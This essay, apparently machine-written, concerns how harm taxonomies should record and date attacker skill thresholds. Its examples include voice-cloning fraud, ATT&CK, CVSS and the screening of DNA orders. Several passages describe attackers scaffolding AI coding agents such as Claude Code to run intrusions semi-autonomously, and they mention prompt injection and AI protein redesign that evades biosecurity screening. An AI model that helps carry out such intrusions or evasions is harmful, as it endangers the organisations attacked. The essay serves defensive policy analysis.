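# Recording and revising attacker skill and resource thresholds in AI harm taxonomies

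## What a harm taxonomy is and how an attacker threshold falls

A harm taxonomy is an ordered set of defined categories of harm that a policy, evaluation or database uses to sort cases. Each category or item, together with its definition and attached data, is an entry. Taxonomies range from a single page to hundreds of entries on several levels. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues, 2026) presents a taxonomy for synthetic voices alone. It is based on 569 incidents, 1,067 direct reports from people in the United States and 2,221 Reddit discussions, and has six broad categories divided into 82 specific risks.

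AI developers use harm taxonomies to decide which dangerous abilities to test a model for, which safeguards to build and whether a model is fit for release. If an entry wrongly limits a harm to expert teams, evaluators will test whether the model helps experts but not whether it helps beginners.

Incident counts depend on the categories too. The FBI's Internet Crime Report for 2025 gave a figure for AI-related scams for the first time, with 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). SecureWorld's article *FBI* (2026) gives the totals for all internet crime as more than a million complaints and $20.877 billion in losses, so AI-related scams made up roughly 2% of complaints and 4% of losses. It also describes the AI figure as a minimum. Readers can't work out the share for earlier years from the older reports,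 because the FBI's complaint centre had never given AI its own section in 25 years.

Much of the practice of keeping such lists comes from computer security. The American non-profit MITRE runs MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of observed attacker behaviour in computer networks, sorted by the attackers' short-term goals ("tactics") and the means they use to reach them ("techniques"). Security teams use it to plan mock attacks, build detection tools and look for gaps in their defences (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, *MITRE ATT&CK*, 2018).

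The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives a software flaw a severity score from 0 to 10. Its specification, FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), separates a flaw's constant properties from those that change over time. Organisations use the score to help decide which flaws to repair first, although it is "not a measure of risk", according to the National Vulnerability Database's *Vulnerability Metrics* page.

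AI risk repositories gather risks from many published lists into one database. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes one that holds 1,725 risks from 74 taxonomies and frameworks, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *About Us* page lists governments, companies and auditors among its users.

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, surveys twelve of these frameworks in the December 2025 version of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Nine set capability thresholds, and a slightly different group of nine state conditions for holding back a release.

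### The attacker in an entry

Voice-cloning fraud makes a simple example. A first version of the entry might read:

> In *voice-cloning fraud*, an attacker imitates a real person's voice with synthetic speech to get money or information from someone who trusts that person.

The definition is sound, and it would have been equally sound ten years ago. But a policy writer cannot tell from it whether the danger comes from a few speech laboratories or from anyone with a telephone. For that the entry needs an attacker threshold: the least skill and resources with which an attacker has a stated chance of causing a given harm, as of a given date. Authors usually express the skill as an actor tier, meaning a named level of attacker ability such as novice, trained individual, expert team or state. With a threshold the entry might continue:

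> *Attacker threshold, as of October 2024:* a novice working alone, with a consumer voice-cloning service and about four minutes of recorded speech from the person being imitated, has a better than even chance of getting a listener to mistake a cloned sentence for a human voice.

Most of that value comes from one experiment. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) cloned 40 voices with a commercial tool, ElevenLabs' Instant Voice Cloning, using around four minutes of speech from each person. Fifty listeners judged whether single sentences, 40 cloned and 40 genuine, were human or AI-generated. Live Science reported that they judged 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices to be human. The paper appeared in September 2025, but the entry should be dated October 2024 because the team collected its data on 8 October 2024.

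The evidence for the word "novice" is weaker, because no novice took part as an attacker. Voice researchers made these clones, regenerated clips that had audible faults, and used programming tools to remove noise and breaths from every recording, real and cloned. TechRadar's summary of the same study put the requirement at minutes of work and minimal expertise, which fits a tool that anyone can use through a web page, but a careful maintainer would mark the tier as an inference.

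The stated chance concerns a listener's verdict on one read sentence, not whether a fraud succeeds. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, come a little closer to measuring the fraud itself. Their participants took a clone and the original for the same person in roughly four cases out of five, and recognised only about 60% of the AI-generated voices as AI-generated. A fraudster still needs a plausible story and a way to collect the money. Sharma and colleagues mention both a school athletic director who faked racist remarks by a principal and criminals who used synthetic executives' voices to authorise transfers of more than $35 million. Both cases involved voice cloning, but giving the two harms the same threshold would be a mistake, since the transfers presumably also required knowledge of how the companies approved payments.

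Some published claims go further than the October 2024 entry. An outlook in Fortune (2025) said that a convincing voice clone needs a few seconds of audio and that people can no longer tell the difference. These claims can be checked against the largest listening study, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller, 2026), which collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 people on 138 speech systems. It found that accuracy on fakes had barely changed since 2021, from 72.9% to 71.2%, while accuracy on genuine recordings had fallen much more, from 72.7% to 64.1%. I don't think the small change in accuracy on fakes proves that the threshold stood still, because an attacker can choose the best tool available, and listeners' accuracy on fakes from commercial systems and those built on language models was only 61.3% to 65.9%. Accuracy figures also don't show how much skill it took to make the fakes.

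Let *p*(*a*, *t*) be the chance that an attacker with skill and resources *a* causes the harm using the tools available at date *t*, and let *c* be the cut-off chance chosen for the taxonomy. The attacker threshold at date *t* is the lowest *a* for which *p*(*a*, *t*) ≥ *c*. If an entry omits *c* or *t*, two people can read it and disagree about whether it is still true.

Uplift is how much a model improves an attacker's chance, speed or cost compared with a stated baseline, which is the set of tools the attacker is assumed to have without that model. The size of the uplift does not determine whether the threshold falls. Suppose novices succeed at an attack 5% of the time with ordinary software and 40% of the time with a new model. The uplift is large, at 35 percentage points, but with a success cut-off of 50% the threshold has not moved. A later model that raises novices' success rate from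 40% to 51% lowers the threshold to the novice tier, with an uplift of only 11 points if the baseline is updated to include the earlier model. Against the original software, the uplift is 46 points. Some developers fix the baseline at a particular date, as OpenAI does when it compares biological and chemical assistance with the tools available in 2021.

### How AI changes who can cause a harm

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) is the early statement of the view that AI would widen the set of capable attackers. The report grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017 and covered roughly the next five years. It is now dated, because its 26 authors knew of no publicly documented AI-based attack when they wrote it, but its reasoning has held up better than its examples.

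They began with two properties of AI systems. A system is "efficient" if, once trained, it does a task faster or more cheaply than a person could, and "scalable" if more computing power or more copies let it do the task many more times. Efficiency lets more people carry out an attack, and scalability lets those who already had the means attack more often. Together they make it worthwhile to attack targets that previously weren't worth the effort. Their main example was spear phishing, fraud by messages tailored to one victim. At the time, it took skilled labour to pick a target, study the target's contacts and write something believable. They argued that automating part of that work would enable more people to do it, perhaps even people who did not speak the victim's language.

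Splitting this widening into five changes helps whoever maintains a taxonomy, because the changes do not all belong in the same place in an entry.

| Change | Example in voice-cloning fraud | What to revise in the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Less skill | The attacker uploads a recording to a consumer service instead of training a speech model | The actor tier |
| Less time | Making the clone takes minutes instead of days | The time needed; the tier may stay |
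| Less money | A cheap subscription replaces paid specialists | The budget |
| Fewer people | One person writes the script, clones the voice and makes the calls | The team size |
| More targets | The same person automates the calls and reaches far more households | The expected number of cases; the threshold stays |

The last row is the easiest to get wrong. According to Fortune, some large retailers report more than 1,000 AI-generated scam calls a day. Those calls might come from many new fraudsters or from a few existing ones with better equipment, and only new fraudsters would be evidence that the threshold has fallen.

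Brundage and colleagues also noted that attackers who feel anonymous or distant from their victims may carry out attacks they would otherwise have avoided. This increases the number of attempts without making anyone more capable. Thresholds can also fall for reasons other than AI. The report's example is the cheap hobby drone, which gave the Islamic State a way to attack from the air. A threshold should come down when the evidence supports it, whatever the cause, but a claim about AI uplift needs separate evidence.

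The 2018 report listed voice imitation under new threats because most people cannot mimic another person's voice realistically. It stated that there was no obvious reason why synthetic speech could not become indistinguishable from real recordings. Sharma and colleagues show that research systems could already imitate a speaker from a few seconds of audio before today's consumer services arrived, but such a system is of little use to a fraudster who cannot run it. Consumer services lower the threshold because fraudsters no longer need to be able to run a research system.

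### Three ways a taxonomy goes out of date

The most obvious failure is a missing category, when a harm or method occurs that fits no entry. Analysts then force the case into a neighbouring entry or leave it out. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) found in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* that ATT&CK had no identifier for an AI agent that runs the successive stages of an attack by itself. In the voice example, a taxonomy that lists only fraud has no place for the harm Müller emphasises, the loss of trust in genuine recordings. Many cases marked "other" are often the first sign that a taxonomy needs a new entry.

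A taxonomy can also have a wrong value in a sound category. If the voice-cloning entry still gave "expert team" as its threshold today, new frauds would fit the definition and be counted correctly, but policies based on the entry would be designed to stop the wrong people. This error is harder to notice than a missing category because routine sorting doesn't reveal it, so someone has to check the value against evidence.

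Unless the AI method produces a different harm, adding an entry to fix a wrong value, such as "AI-enabled voice fraud" beside "voice fraud", splits one count across two lines and leaves the old threshold uncorrected.

The remaining failure is a scale that no longer separates cases. Suppose a taxonomy has four actor tiers and, over a few years, correct revisions bring nearly all its fraud entries down to "novice". Each value is right, but a policy that ranks its fraud safeguards by tier can no longer tell most of them apart. The number of techniques an attacker uses has become less informative in a similar way. It was once a rough sign of a capable group, but Guru and colleagues found it only weakly related to risk among AI-assisted attackers. Maintainers can spot the problem by checking how values are spread across the whole taxonomy. Fixing it takes more work than correcting an entry, because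 a new scale means scoring every entry again.

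## Documented cases of taxonomies that went out of date

Each of these failures has happened to a taxonomy with competent maintainers. ATT&CK is the best-documented recent case, because an AI developer compared it with a year of activity by real attackers.

### Cyber attackers in ATT&CK

ATT&CK lists attackers' techniques but has no field for the skill each one requires, although CAPEC, MITRE's older catalogue of attack patterns, does. Analysts instead estimated a group's skill from how many techniques it used and whether it could carry out every stage of an intrusion, from scouting the target to stealing its data.

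AI was a small part of the catalogue. Version 18, which MITRE's *Version History* dates from 28 October 2025 to 27 April 2026, had an entry for attackers who obtain AI tools. MITRE describes this as "outsourcing or automating certain tasks", such as reconnaissance and basic scripts. In its blog post for version 18, MITRE was still asking about attackers' use of AI.

Some attackers had already gone much further, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, could see this in its customers' accounts. Guru and colleagues at Anthropic studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The sample was not random, because the team kept only the banned accounts with enough detail to map onto ATT&CK. They summarised each account's activity, picked out the techniques and matched them to version 18 of the framework. This produced 13,873 observations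 covering 482 techniques and sub-techniques and all 14 tactics.

Every observation fitted a category, so there was no build-up of cases marked "other" to warn the team. The team found the gap only when it scored how worrying each account was and compared the scores with the technique lists.

They called their measure the AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES). It runs from 0 to 100 and adds three parts:

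ARiES = *T* + *V* + *I*, where *T* and *V* go up to 35 and *I* up to 30

*T* (threat) covers the attacker's intent, technical sophistication and efforts to avoid detection. *V* (vulnerability) covers how much the model could help cause the harm and how well the interface suits automation. *I* (impact) covers the actual or potential consequences.

Conventional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero anywhere makes the whole risk zero. That suits a forecast of whether an attack will succeed, but Guru and colleagues wanted to know which accounts deserved a defender's attention, so ARiES adds the factors instead. Suppose someone with clear criminal intent has built working malware but has no known victim, and scores *T* = 28, *V* = 25 and *I* = 0. Multiplying these gives 0, while adding them gives 53. Guru and colleagues accept that the sum doesn't predict success. An account at 80 is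 more worrying than one at 40, but not necessarily twice as likely to cause harm. An attacker threshold depends on a chance of success, so it can't be derived from an ARiES score.

The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. The median number of techniques per account was 16 in both halves, so tracking only that count would have shown no change. Attackers did change what they used the model for. Requests to develop malware and other tools fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%, while account discovery (listing the user accounts on a system) rose by 8.9% and automated data theft by 6.2%. Attackers do the last two after breaking in. Using a model to move from one compromised machine to another was still rare (54 accounts), but those accounts scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

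Skill was also a poor guide to *T*. Technical sophistication is one component of *T*, so the team removed it from the total before correlating it with what remained. The correlation was *r* = 0.28, which means that differences in sophistication account for roughly 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. The number of techniques was no better a guide, at *r* = 0.27. However, Claude graded sophistication from each account's prompts and use of tools, so an expert who delegates work in short, plain requests may look less skilled than they are.

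#### Why the most dangerous attacker looked ordinary

The attacker with the maximum score of 100 was GTG-1002, Anthropic's label for a group that MITRE describes as a likely China-linked espionage actor. In September 2025 it attacked about 30 organisations in government, finance, technology and chemicals. The group connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to open-source security-testing tools and built software around it ("scaffolding") that let the model carry out successive stages of an intrusion. The model chose what to probe next and adapted to unfamiliar systems, while people set the strategy and directed the final extraction of data.

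This came to 30 techniques across 13 tactics. Dozens of medium-risk accounts had a similar profile, and several low-risk accounts had more than 30 techniques.

GTG-1002 was unusual for the order and speed of its steps and for who decided on the next one, and a technique list records none of these. If ten specialists carry out 30 techniques over three months, and one agent carries out the same 30 in a few days against several targets at once, their technique lists are identical.

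The count also varies between analysts. MITRE's table for the same campaign lists 26 techniques and sub-techniques but omits three that Guru and colleagues mention, including remote login to other machines. The two teams may have worked from different evidence or applied different inclusion rules, but a measure of skill should not depend on either.

The study has limits as a basis for revising a threshold. It covers only accounts that one company caught, so it omits attackers who used other developers' models or left too little trace. Anthropic designed the score and applied it to its own data. The study acknowledges that better detection may explain part of the rise from 33% to 56%. Stronger models may explain another part, because *V* measures what the model can contribute and would rise even if the attackers stayed the same. The study doesn't measure uplift, because it has no comparison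 with what these people could have done without Claude. Its most relevant observation for a threshold is that low- and mid-skilled attackers had begun to use models in live operations, but it doesn't report how many of them succeeded.

The ATT&CK categories in Anthropic's study were already out of date when it was published. On 28 April 2026, 36 days earlier, MITRE released ATT&CK version 19, which replaced the tactic Defense Evasion with two new ones, Stealth and Defense Impairment. Defense Evasion was the study's largest category, present in 84.4% of accounts. Most of the study's data should be easy to convert, because 94% of Defense Evasion techniques only needed a new tactic label, according to Hermes Codex's *CTI Analysis* (2026).

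#### How MITRE responded, and how long it took

Anthropic's report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* disclosed the GTG-1002 campaign on 13 November 2025, according to Malpedia, a malware reference library. This was 16 days after MITRE released version 18 of ATT&CK. MITRE publishes a major version every April and October, so the next one was due in April 2026.

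| ATT&CK version | Release date | Time from the disclosure | AI-related content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 28 October 2025 | 16 days before | An entry for attackers who obtain AI tools |
| 19 | 28 April 2026 | 166 days after | Techniques for querying public AI services and for generating content; an entry for the GTG-1002 campaign; malware that consults a language model while it runs |
| 20 | 13 October 2026 | 334 days after | Techniques for direct and indirect prompt injection; an entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems |

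MITRE's release notes give the dates of the two later versions, *Updates* (2026) for April and *Updates* (2026) for October. MITRE therefore took about five and a half months to add an entry for the campaign, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)*, mostly because of its release calendar. Version 18 was current for only 182 days.

Version 19 still did not include the identifier for autonomous orchestration that Guru and colleagues had found missing. MITRE's entry for GTG-1002 gives an identifier to each scan and each theft of credentials, but describes the orchestration only in the introductory text.

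Version 20 of MITRE ATT&CK very probably still has no technique for orchestration. It has nine more techniques and sub-techniques for business networks than version 19. Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix* marks the new ones, and seven of the nine fall under the first eight tactics, which include Execution and Resource Development, where an orchestration technique would most naturally go. None of the seven is for orchestration. They include Anti-Automation Evasion and the two kinds of prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds instructions to someone else's AI system. The other two are under later tactics, such as Discovery and Lateral Movement. A maintainer who relies on this conclusion should check those two in MITRE's machine-readable list of changes.

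If the entry is still missing, the gap has lasted more than a year and through two major releases, too long to be explained by the release schedule. Anthropic reported in June that it was discussing the matter with MITRE, but MITRE may have decided against adding an entry. Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) describes an approach in version 19 that focuses on behaviour, whatever tool the attacker uses. The new technique for generating content follows that approach, since it applies whether a person or a model writes the text.

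#### Whether the techniques have changed at all

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) takes a similar view in its alert of 30 November 2026, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks*. The alert reports numerous incidents in which attackers used packages of AI agents to automate stages of an intrusion. The packages it names include ARTEX, PentAGI and HexStrike. The victims included federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. According to CISA, these packages let attackers work faster, reach more organisations and try a wider variety of routes into each one, but they don't change the attackers' techniques or the weaknesses those techniques exploit.

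THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) found the same pattern in research released around the Black Hat security conference in August. Even Anthropic's data support CISA on this point, because all 13,873 observations fitted existing categories. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) describes the same class of tools more dramatically, as "a new paradigm of machine-speed intrusions".

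Under CISA's interpretation, a catalogue of techniques needs no new entry, but figures that depend on speed and volume need revising, such as the expected number of cases, the time allowed for repairing a flaw and the time a security team has to respond. A new category for "AI-run intrusion" would split the counts for techniques the catalogue already covers, just as a separate entry for AI-enabled voice fraud would.

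In Anthropic's view, a catalogue that records only techniques does not distinguish its most dangerous attacker from dozens of moderately dangerous ones. It also needs to record how an attacker links techniques together and how much of the attack runs without human involvement.

The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because CISA is describing the individual steps and Anthropic is describing how attackers combine them. CISA's advice is also compatible with Anthropic's reading. CISA tells defenders to watch for high-volume bursts of activity as a sign of these tools, and an analyst who finds such a burst will want somewhere to record it. Adding a field for the incident's degree of autonomy would accommodate both readings without changing the list of techniques.

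Attacker thresholds may still need revising despite CISA's alert, because the skill needed to use a technique can fall even when the technique stays the same. WaterISAC, the water sector's security network, gives an example in *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*. An attacker with no demonstrated knowledge of industrial control systems identified and tried a route towards them within hours of entering a utility's office network. WaterISAC concludes that AI is enabling more attackers to target such systems, though these attacks are not yet autonomous or highly sophisticated.

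The GTG-1002 case supports the same conclusion. In September 2025 a group with probable links to a state built its own scaffolding. Fourteen months later, a CISA alert named five such packages, and its reading list included a Microsoft article on cybercriminals who use ARTEX against the financial sector. An entry that gave "state" as the threshold for AI-orchestrated intrusion may have been reasonable in late 2025, but it would need a review now. The alert does not report how skilled the users were, so it is a reason to review the threshold but not enough evidence to set a new one.

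ATT&CK thus went out of date in two ways. It lacked a category for orchestration, which is a gap at least for anyone who needs to record it. Analysts had also used the number of techniques as an informal scale of skill, and that number no longer separated cases. ATT&CK has never recorded attacker thresholds, so it had none that could be wrong, but its users were left to rely on the count.

### Smallpox, horsepox and the screening of DNA orders

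After smallpox was eradicated in 1980, policymakers treated existing stocks of the virus as the source of danger. The official stocks are in two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, and planners also worried about samples a government might have secretly kept. An attacker therefore had to be a state, or someone who could steal from one. The World Health Organization's Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research oversees work with the smallpox virus.

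Advances in making DNA to order undermined that assumption. In 2002 scientists reported building poliovirus, which has a much smaller genome than smallpox, from synthetic DNA. In 2015 an independent group advising WHO concluded that synthesis had made it possible in principle to recreate smallpox. David Evans and his colleagues at the University of Alberta then reconstructed horsepox, a relative of smallpox that no longer seems to circulate in nature, as part of work on a vaccine. Evans told the WHO committee about it in November 2016, and the team published the work in *PLOS ONE* in January 2018.

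The committee's report of the 2016 meeting, quoted in *Science* in July 2017, said the work had not required exceptional biochemical knowledge or skills, significant funds or significant time. *Science* reported that it cost about $100,000 and took about half a year. In effect, the committee had revised the skill, funding and time components of an attacker threshold.

The committee recorded its corrected judgement at the same meeting where it learned of the horsepox result, but this was 14 years after the poliovirus work.

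The sentence is a weaker threshold than it sounds because "exceptional" has no meaning without a comparison, and the committee specified no actor tier or chance of success. Evans's laboratory had worked with poxviruses for many years, and specialists tend to underrate skills they use every day. The voice-cloning experiment had the same problem, since researchers made the clones. Evans's team also made horsepox, not smallpox. The evidence justified lowering the threshold from a holder of existing stocks to an experienced virus laboratory, but it did not show what a beginner could do.

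The definition of the harm, a deliberate release of smallpox, remained correct throughout, and only the assumption about who could carry out a release was wrong.

In a more recent case from biology, AI tools for protein design weakened an assumption behind DNA screening lists. Many companies that make DNA to order check each request with software that looks for resemblance to known dangerous sequences. This works as long as a dangerous protein resembles one already on record. The AI tools can propose a protein whose sequence looks unfamiliar but which may do the same thing as a known dangerous one.

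In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025), Wittmann and colleagues tested several screening programs on redesigned versions of proteins of concern. The programs recognised the originals well but missed many of the redesigned versions. The team told the developers and worked with them on updates, which improved detection considerably, although some redesigned versions still got through. The work began in 2023, and the paper appeared in October 2025, after companies had started to adopt the fixes. The team also restricted access to some of its data to avoid helping anyone exploit the gap.

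The team worked only on computers and made none of the proteins, so the study tested how the software performed but not whether the redesigned versions would have worked. It also provides little evidence about attacker thresholds, because turning a sequence that passes the screening into a usable weapon would take much more work and laboratory skill.

In this case, the list was out of date because it had no entry that matched the redesigned proteins. Adding entries would not have fixed this, because a design tool can produce new variants faster than anyone can list them. The developers had to change how the software decides that an order matches an entry. A harm taxonomy may need a similar change if its definitions describe the familiar form of a harm but the policy is concerned with the harm's effect.

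### Heartbleed and the CVSS scale

Heartbleed, made public on 7 April 2014, was a flaw in OpenSSL, the software that a large share of websites used to encrypt their traffic. The security writer Bruce Schneier rated its severity 11 on a scale of 1 to 10. Anyone on the internet could repeatedly make a vulnerable server return pieces of its working memory, usually without leaving a trace. These could contain passwords or the private keys that protected all of the site's communications.

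Heartbleed scored 5.0 under version 2 of CVSS, which dated from 2007. The National Vulnerability Database rated scores from 4.0 to 6.9 as medium, so an organisation that fixed its "high" flaws first would have left Heartbleed for later.

The arithmetic shows where the problem lay. For any flaw with some impact, version 2 calculated the score as

Score = 1.176 × (0.6 × Impact + 0.4 × Exploitability − 1.5)

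Heartbleed's exploitability score was 10.0, the maximum, because an attacker could reach the flaw over the network, needed no password and faced no special obstacles. That score correctly reflected how easy the attack was. The impact score was only 2.9. Version 2 rated loss of confidentiality as none, partial or complete, and "complete" meant that the attacker could read everything on the system. With Heartbleed the attacker got limited pieces of memory and could not choose their contents, so the correct rating was "partial". The formula combines the two scores to give 4.99, which rounds to 5.0.

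A flaw that let a remote attacker read a harmless list of file names would have had the same inputs and the same score. The scale measured how much of the system's data leaked, but not how valuable the data were. It also counted only harm to the vulnerable machine. If an attacker used a stolen key to impersonate a bank's website, the score excluded the harm to the bank's customers. Rating the data leak "complete" would have raised the score only to 7.8.

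The National Vulnerability Database kept Heartbleed's score at 5.0, as the rules required, and added a note that the leaked memory could hold keys and passwords that would make further attacks possible. FIRST, which maintains CVSS, had begun work on version 3 before Heartbleed and released it in June 2015, 14 months after the bug was disclosed. Version 3 allows the highest confidentiality rating when an attacker obtains only some information but its disclosure has a direct and serious effect, as with a web server's private keys. Heartbleed scores 7.5 under version 3, which is in the "high" band.

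The problem with Heartbleed's score was the scale in version 2 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which no longer separated cases. Nobody had misjudged the vulnerability, and its category, disclosure of information, already existed, so correcting the single entry could not have helped while version 2 remained in force. Even in 2014, readers could see from the separate components that the attack required almost nothing of the attacker, unless they used only the total score.

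## Where in the taxonomy attacker skill belongs

CVSS version 2 underrated Heartbleed because it had no place to record the value of the leaked data. An AI harm taxonomy likewise needs a place to record attacker skill, and where it is recorded determines what a maintainer has to do when an attack gets easier.

| Design | Example | Main advantage | What changes when an attack gets easier |
|---|---|---|---|
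| Catalogue behaviour and leave skill out | ATT&CK | Analysts can check entries against what attackers did | Nothing |
| Hold skill constant | CVSS base metrics | Scores stay comparable between flaws and over the years | Nothing |
| Write skill into the entry | CAPEC | Readers find everything in one place | Someone has to edit the entry |
| Keep skill in a dated layer attached to a stable entry | CVSS threat metrics, in part | The judgement can change while the definition stays put | The maintainer adds a record and keeps the old one |

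### Leaving skill out

MITRE's ATT&CK entry *Spearphishing Voice* covers attackers who talk someone into giving them access to a system over the phone, often by posing as a trusted source or creating a sense of urgency. That description fits a practised con artist and a teenager with a voice-cloning service equally well, so MITRE doesn't need to edit it when cloning gets cheaper. An investigator with a recording of the call can usually tell whether the entry applies, but the recording is much weaker evidence of how skilled the caller was.

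The MIT AI Risk Repository leaves skill out as well, although it records more about causes than ATT&CK does. Slattery and colleagues sort its risks with a causal taxonomy of three variables:

- Entity: whether a human, an AI system or something else causes the risk.
- Intent: whether the outcome is intentional, unintentional or unspecified.
- Timing: whether the risk arises before deployment, after it or at an unspecified time.

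Voice-cloning fraud would be classified as human, intentional and post-deployment, as it would have been when only speech laboratories could clone a voice. The repository's other classification, by subject, has a domain for malicious actors but divides it by what the actors do, not by how capable they are. A policy writer can therefore take a broad list of harms from the repository but has to find the attacker thresholds elsewhere.

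The disadvantage of this design is that people who need a measure of skill will improvise one, as ATT&CK's users did by counting techniques.

### Holding skill constant

Version 4.0 of CVSS has four groups of metrics, which FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) separates by what can change them.

**Base metrics** describe the flaw itself and stay the same over time and across users. The software's maker usually sets them. Five concern exploitability: where the attacker must be, which built-in defences the attacker must get around, whether the attack depends on particular running conditions, what access rights it needs, and whether another person must take part. Six more measure the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, both in the vulnerable system and in other systems.

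**Threat metrics** cover what changes over time. There is only one, Exploit Maturity, which rates the available attack code and any reported attacks.

**Environmental metrics** let an organisation adjust the score to its own circumstances, for instance because a firewall shields the vulnerable machine.

**Supplemental metrics** add information, such as whether attackers can automate the attack, without affecting the score.

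The base metrics hold attacker skill constant. FIRST tells analysts to assume that the attacker knows the flaw perfectly and the target system well. An attack that works every time has low complexity, "independent of the attacker's knowledge or capabilities". This lets two analysts agree on a score without first agreeing on who the typical attacker is.

Exploit Maturity reflects attacker skill indirectly. FIRST notes that easy-to-use attack code adds unskilled people to the pool of potential attackers, so the metric records one of the main reasons an attack can come to require less skill, although it doesn't measure anyone's ability.

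#### One flaw, three scores

Suppose a network device has a flaw that gives an attacker complete control of it from anywhere on the internet, with no password and no help from a user. CVSS writes the base values as a line of abbreviations called a vector. It starts with the version, `CVSS:4.0`, and continues with three groups of values, all separated by slashes:

- `AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:N/UI:N` puts the five exploitability metrics at their most dangerous setting.
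- `VC:H/VI:H/VA:H` gives high impact on the device.
- `SC:N/SI:N/SA:N` gives no impact on other systems.

For version 4.0, FIRST sorted about 15 million possible vectors into 270 sets of similar severity and had experts rank the sets, rather than using a single formula like the one that produced Heartbleed's 5.0. Six digits identify each set, and 0 is the most severe level in each position. This flaw belongs to set 0002*x*0. The 2 reflects the lack of impact on other systems, and *x* depends only on Exploit Maturity.

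The calculator looks up the score for the set and then subtracts a little if the flaw is less severe than the worst member of the set. Here the deduction is zero. The flaw has the worst possible values everywhere except in its impact on other systems, and there the calculator makes no deduction because no lower level exists. The scores therefore come straight from the lookup table in FIRST's calculator:

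| Exploit Maturity | When it applies | Set | Score | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreported | No known public attack code, attacks or tools that simplify them | 000220 | 8.1 | High |
| Proof-of-Concept | Public attack code, but no known attacks or simplifying tools | 000210 | 8.9 | High |
| Attacked | Reported attacks, or tools that simplify them | 000200 | 9.3 | Critical |
| Not Defined | No reliable information | 000200 | 9.3 | Critical |

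If a researcher publishes attack code on Wednesday and criminals use it on Friday, the score rises from 8.1 to 8.9 and then to 9.3, while the base vector stays the same. Adding `/E:U`, `/E:P` or `/E:A` to the vector in FIRST's online calculator reproduces these scores.

The environmental group works the same way. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* uses this vector and lowers the score from 9.3 to 8.7 for a device behind a firewall. Similarly, a bank that calls customers back on a known number before moving their money could record a higher threshold in its own copy of a harm taxonomy, but the shared entry should stay as it is.

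#### What the threat metric lacks

As the last row of the table shows, CVSS assumes the worst case when nobody has assessed Exploit Maturity, so an unassessed flaw scores the same as one that criminals are using. According to FIRST's guide, only 3% to 5% of catalogued flaws have known exploits, so the default overstates the threat for most of them. A harm taxonomy that assumed "novice" wherever it lacked evidence would have the same problem, and readers couldn't tell its few well-supported novice thresholds from the guesses. It's better to record "not assessed" and set the level of caution in the policy.

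FIRST partly makes up for this by labelling each score with the metric groups used to calculate it. A CVSS-B score uses only the base metrics, and a CVSS-BT score also includes an assessment of the threat.

The vector also has no date, so a reader can't tell whether `E:P` was assigned this morning or three years ago. FIRST recommends updating threat information as often as possible, but the guide leaves the timetable to each organisation. An attacker threshold therefore needs to include the date of the judgement as part of its value.

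#### Has AI made the exploitability metrics obsolete?

TechRadar's *AI tools have made vulnerability exploitation faster and easier*, an opinion article by a director at the software-security company Black Duck, argues that CVSS relies on an outdated assumption. Turning a published description of a flaw into a working attack used to take expertise and often weeks of work, but AI coding tools can now do it in hours or minutes. Defenders can therefore no longer count on having time when a flaw is rated high complexity, or on being safe when no attack code is public.

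This criticism is wrong about the base metrics. Attack Complexity records whether the attacker must get around a defence such as address randomisation, which shuffles the locations of a program's parts in memory. It has never measured skill or delay, and FIRST explicitly excludes the time and number of attempts an attack takes. If a model defeats the randomisation in an hour and a specialist would have needed three weeks, the correct rating is still "high" because the defence was there in both cases.

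The article is right that some security teams treated high complexity scores as a sign that they could wait, but that was always a misreading.

The objection is stronger against Exploit Maturity. In the example above, a flaw's score drops by 1.2 points because no attack code is known, and that discount is harder to justify if anyone with a model can produce the code on demand. However, most published scores don't include the discount, because public databases usually give only base scores, which already assume that attackers have a working exploit.

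AI may cause a different problem for this metric. A flaw also counts as "Attacked" when tools that simplify attacks on it are available, even privately. FIRST's definition doesn't specify whether a general-purpose AI agent that can exploit most documented flaws is such a tool. If it is, almost every documented flaw qualifies as "Attacked" and the metric no longer distinguishes one flaw from another.

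CVSS base scores always assume a highly knowledgeable attacker, so they do not become wrong when AI makes attackers more capable. For the same reason, they cannot show that a threshold has fallen.

### Writing skill into the entry

CAPEC, the MITRE catalogue of attack patterns, does record what an attacker needs. Its entry for telephone fraud, MITRE's *CAPEC-656*, includes these fields:

| Field | Content for Voice Phishing |
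|---|---|
| Likelihood of attack | High |
| Typical severity | High |
| Skills required | Medium: basic knowledge of obtaining, designing and building websites |
| Resources required | Legitimate-looking telephone numbers |
| Content history | Submitted 17 December 2020; no later changes |

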